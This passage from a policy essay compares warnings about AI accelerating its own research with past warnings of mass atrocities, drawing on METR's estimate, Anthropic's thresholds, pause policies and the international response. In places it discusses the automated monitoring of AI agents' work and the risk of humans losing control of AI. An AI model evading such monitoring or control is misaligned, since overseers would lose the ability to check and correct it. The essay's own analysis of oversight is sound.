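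METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to measure the speed-up, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

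"Twice as fast" is less exact than it sounds. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so a speed-up on one index may look different on another. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (Epoch AI) dates an earlier near-doubling in the pace of progress to April 2024, around when developers began training models to reason at length. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

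Researchers also disagree about how much faster people must work for overall progress to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If the two used to contribute equally and only software speeds up, software progress has to triple for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
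2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. If both matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of the researchers' speed, so they must work four to nine times as fast.
3. The easy ideas run out sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more. Cotra's rough guess is ten times.

Whether a given speed-up would double progress depends heavily on the assumed conversion between the two. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a fivefold speed-up would be enough, and that an earlier Anthropic statement implies about fortyfold. According to Cotra, Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. That would more than double progress under Redwood's conversion but fall far short of doubling it under the one implied by Anthropic's statement.

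AI can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. According to the website Globaia, METR found that the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers. On its own, AI is not yet able to produce major advances in the core work of training models, although researchers see "signs of life".

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of another measurement, pretraining loss (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Pretraining loss shows how well a model compresses text before further training teaches it to write code or act as an assistant. Researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining.

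Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, and they see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so the estimate and their view could both be right. Anthropic has met a human bottleneck of this kind, as people there can no longer review code as fast as Claude writes it.

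### The two kinds of warning compared

The comparisons with atrocities below are analogies rather than research findings, except where a named source makes them.

| Feature | Mass atrocities | AI acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Enough to calculate base rates | No catastrophe of the kind predicted |
| Source of the danger | Armed groups that usually intend the harm | Competing developers who mostly hope to do good |
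| Who warns | Officials, journalists, NGOs and researchers | Often the builders themselves |
| Evidence | Witnesses, leaked documents, satellite images | Largely inside companies |
| Governments warned | Mostly distant bystanders | At risk themselves, and likely to gain from speed |
| Law | Genocide is a crime everywhere, with a duty to prevent it | No agreed wrong in doing research quickly |
| Expert opinion | Agrees that mass killing is a harm, if not on its likelihood | Disputes whether the harm is real |
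| Time to respond | Often months | May shrink as research speeds up |

Forecasters can estimate the risk of a mass killing from past ones, but they have no past cases in which AI research sped up and people lost control. This makes the probability of harm from AI acceleration much harder to judge. Researchers can roughly measure the acceleration, but the warning's other claim, that people won't keep up, rests mainly on argument and on smaller incidents.

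The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless or harmful, while those that wait for proof may act too late. Leaders who received warnings of atrocities faced the same choice, but they had precedents to help them.

AI developers know more than outsiders about the systems they are building, but they also have a product to sell. The closest parallel in Rwanda is Turatsinze, who had inside knowledge because he trained the militia he warned about, and whose motives officials distrusted. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* notes that Anthropic is selling Claude as a productivity revolution while warning that the world may need an emergency brake. A claim like "our product may soon improve itself"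 could be a boast or a warning. But a company's interest in a claim doesn't make it false, and the sensible response is to check it, as the UN should have done with Turatsinze's warning in January 1994.

Warnings about AI acceleration are harder to check than warnings about atrocities. The Yale laboratory that watched El Fasher didn't need the RSF's permission to buy satellite images, whereas METR needed Anthropic's permission to investigate inside the company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR took no payment for the work but acknowledges that AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

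In one respect, governments are better placed to respond to AI than they were to respond to Darfur or El Fasher. A few companies do most of the leading research, at known locations, and the American government can pass laws that bind many of them without Security Council approval. Other countries have far less influence over those companies.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI doing research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. They expect this to force a quick succession of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons, AI-assisted dictatorship and control of AI, and they think some preparation can't wait until better AI is available to help. If events had run ten times as fast in 1962, the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours, but the officials handling it would still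 have thought and held meetings at normal speed.

### Whether the earlier explanations apply

Warnings about AI acceleration are filtered in almost the same way as Dallaire's cable was, with people outside receiving a tidier account than people inside. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

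Anthropic has a better reason for secrecy than the UN had. It says the redacted details could accelerate other developers. If so, publishing a warning might add to the danger. The public can still learn from an evaluator's overall judgement. For example, in May METR (2026) publicly criticised an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research, saying it did not adequately support its conclusion.

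Some of the filtering is now automatic. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of its agents' work each week for a further check, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer, according to IT之家. An inquiry could later ask officials in New York why they softened or withheld messages, but it may be much harder to reconstruct why software ranked a record too low.

**Competing priorities matter more with AI.** Over Darfur, diplomats put off one goal to protect another, and could in principle have pursued both. With AI, the benefits and the danger come from the same research. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and fears leaving it to authoritarian powers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share prospectus to mean that its business will lose to rivals unless AI helps build AI. Governments hope the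 same research will bring economic growth and military advantage. Ministers who delay a response should still set a date to review the decision, as diplomats should have over Darfur, but a review in a year's time may be too late.

**Framing also affects how officials respond to warnings about AI, though no single word matters as much as "genocide" did.** Officials who see AI as a race will tend to treat acceleration as good news, or at least as a reason to go faster, while those who see it as an ordinary technology will leave it to existing regulators. The nearest thing to a genocide finding is a developer's statement that it has crossed one of its own thresholds. The distinction between "less than 2" and 1.97 resembles the one American spokesmen carefully drew between "acts of genocide" and "genocide".

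**Weak media pressure explains less in the case of AI.** Reporters usually arrived after massacres had begun, but they are covering AI acceleration before any catastrophe. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) appeared on the day METR released its findings. But journalists can only report the estimate, not examine the redacted evidence, and there is little to film. As with Goražde, publicity is more likely to help if it includes a specific request to undecided officials. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats one such request, journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

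There is still no one with the duty, authority and money to respond to warnings about the pace of the AI industry as a whole. Anthropic has a stated duty to respond to its own thresholds, and the authority and money to do so, but a developer controls only its own research. METR can investigate but can't give orders.

**Preventing harm from AI earns even less credit than preventing atrocities.** If developers slow down and nothing goes wrong, critics can say the danger was imaginary. Evaluators of atrocity prevention could compare many countries over time, but there is only one AI industry. A developer that slows down alone also gains little safety and may lose its lead. In the earlier model of a leader's incentives, acting on the informant's report brought a benefit of 1.3 points and a loss of 1. If rivals carry on, so that slowing down removes only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the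 benefit falls to 0.26. These numbers are also invented, but they show why a developer might sincerely support a joint slowdown and refuse to slow down alone.

**The comparison partly reverses on political will.** Western governments seldom asked anyone to make them do more about Rwanda or Darfur, whereas several leading AI developers have asked governments to help slow their industry. Anthropic says it expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Amodei says some forms of co-ordination between companies raise legal difficulties and will need government support. If the companies mean what they say, the problem looks more like co-ordination than unwillingness. Governments that could remove the legal obstacles but choose not to are closer to the governments in the earlier cases.

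### Thresholds, the Paris Call and the UN's one-year deadline

Under Anthropic's standard, a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Existing links between warning and action mostly fall short of this.

| Link | Who must decide | What | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's acceleration threshold | Anthropic | Whether AI has doubled its rate of progress, which calls for more monitoring and safety work | When it observes or expects the doubling |
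| OpenAI's proposed common limits | Each developer | Whether it understands and monitors AI well enough to pass the next limit | Before passing the limit |
| Paris Call | Signatories | Outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts about serious incidents | No deadline |
| Guterres's call | UN member states | A global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight | Within a year |

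Many developers now publish capability thresholds and say what they will do on reaching them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets its acceleration threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the rate it would have had without much help from AI, provided that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

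Counting expectations is sensible because a speed-up appears in benchmarks only after the research that caused it. Anthropic admitted in the same prospectus that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking it had not. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

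If Anthropic crosses the threshold, its policy calls for it to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems, and report its findings for outside review, but does not oblige it to stop. The policy also recommends more demanding steps for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The arrangement therefore resembles a rule that requires officials to meet more than one that requires them to respond. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, even though it would bear the consequences of saying so.

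Three weeks later, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause is stronger evidence of willingness than an essay, because releases bring in money. But pausing releases doesn't by itself slow research, because a company can keep using its unreleased models to build better ones.

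OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the common limits in November. Each developer would promise not to let its pretraining loss, or other measures, pass a certain point until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This promise has a clearer trigger than most safety promises. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could make a model much better at research without approaching its limit.

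The governments' commitments are vaguer. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The signatories set no common limits on risk, but their promise to share alerts could still help filter warnings if they agree on what counts as a serious incident and who must reply to an alert.

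Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree on a global framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Unlike the Paris signatories, he set a deadline, but he can't compel anyone to meet it. Governments can let such deadlines pass, as the African Union's subcommittee on Sudan did. If AI progress continues at twice its earlier rate, AI will advance as much during a year of negotiation as it used to in two years.

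Deadlines work better when the person who sets one also controls the work. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build a system that could find weaknesses in its safeguards as well as outside testers do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October. A government could set itself a similarly limited task. For example, once a developer crossed an acceleration threshold, the government could have 30 days to decide whether to require outside evaluators at every leading company. Ministers could make that decision without first settling whether AI will escape human control, and any evaluators they required would give them better evidence on the question.
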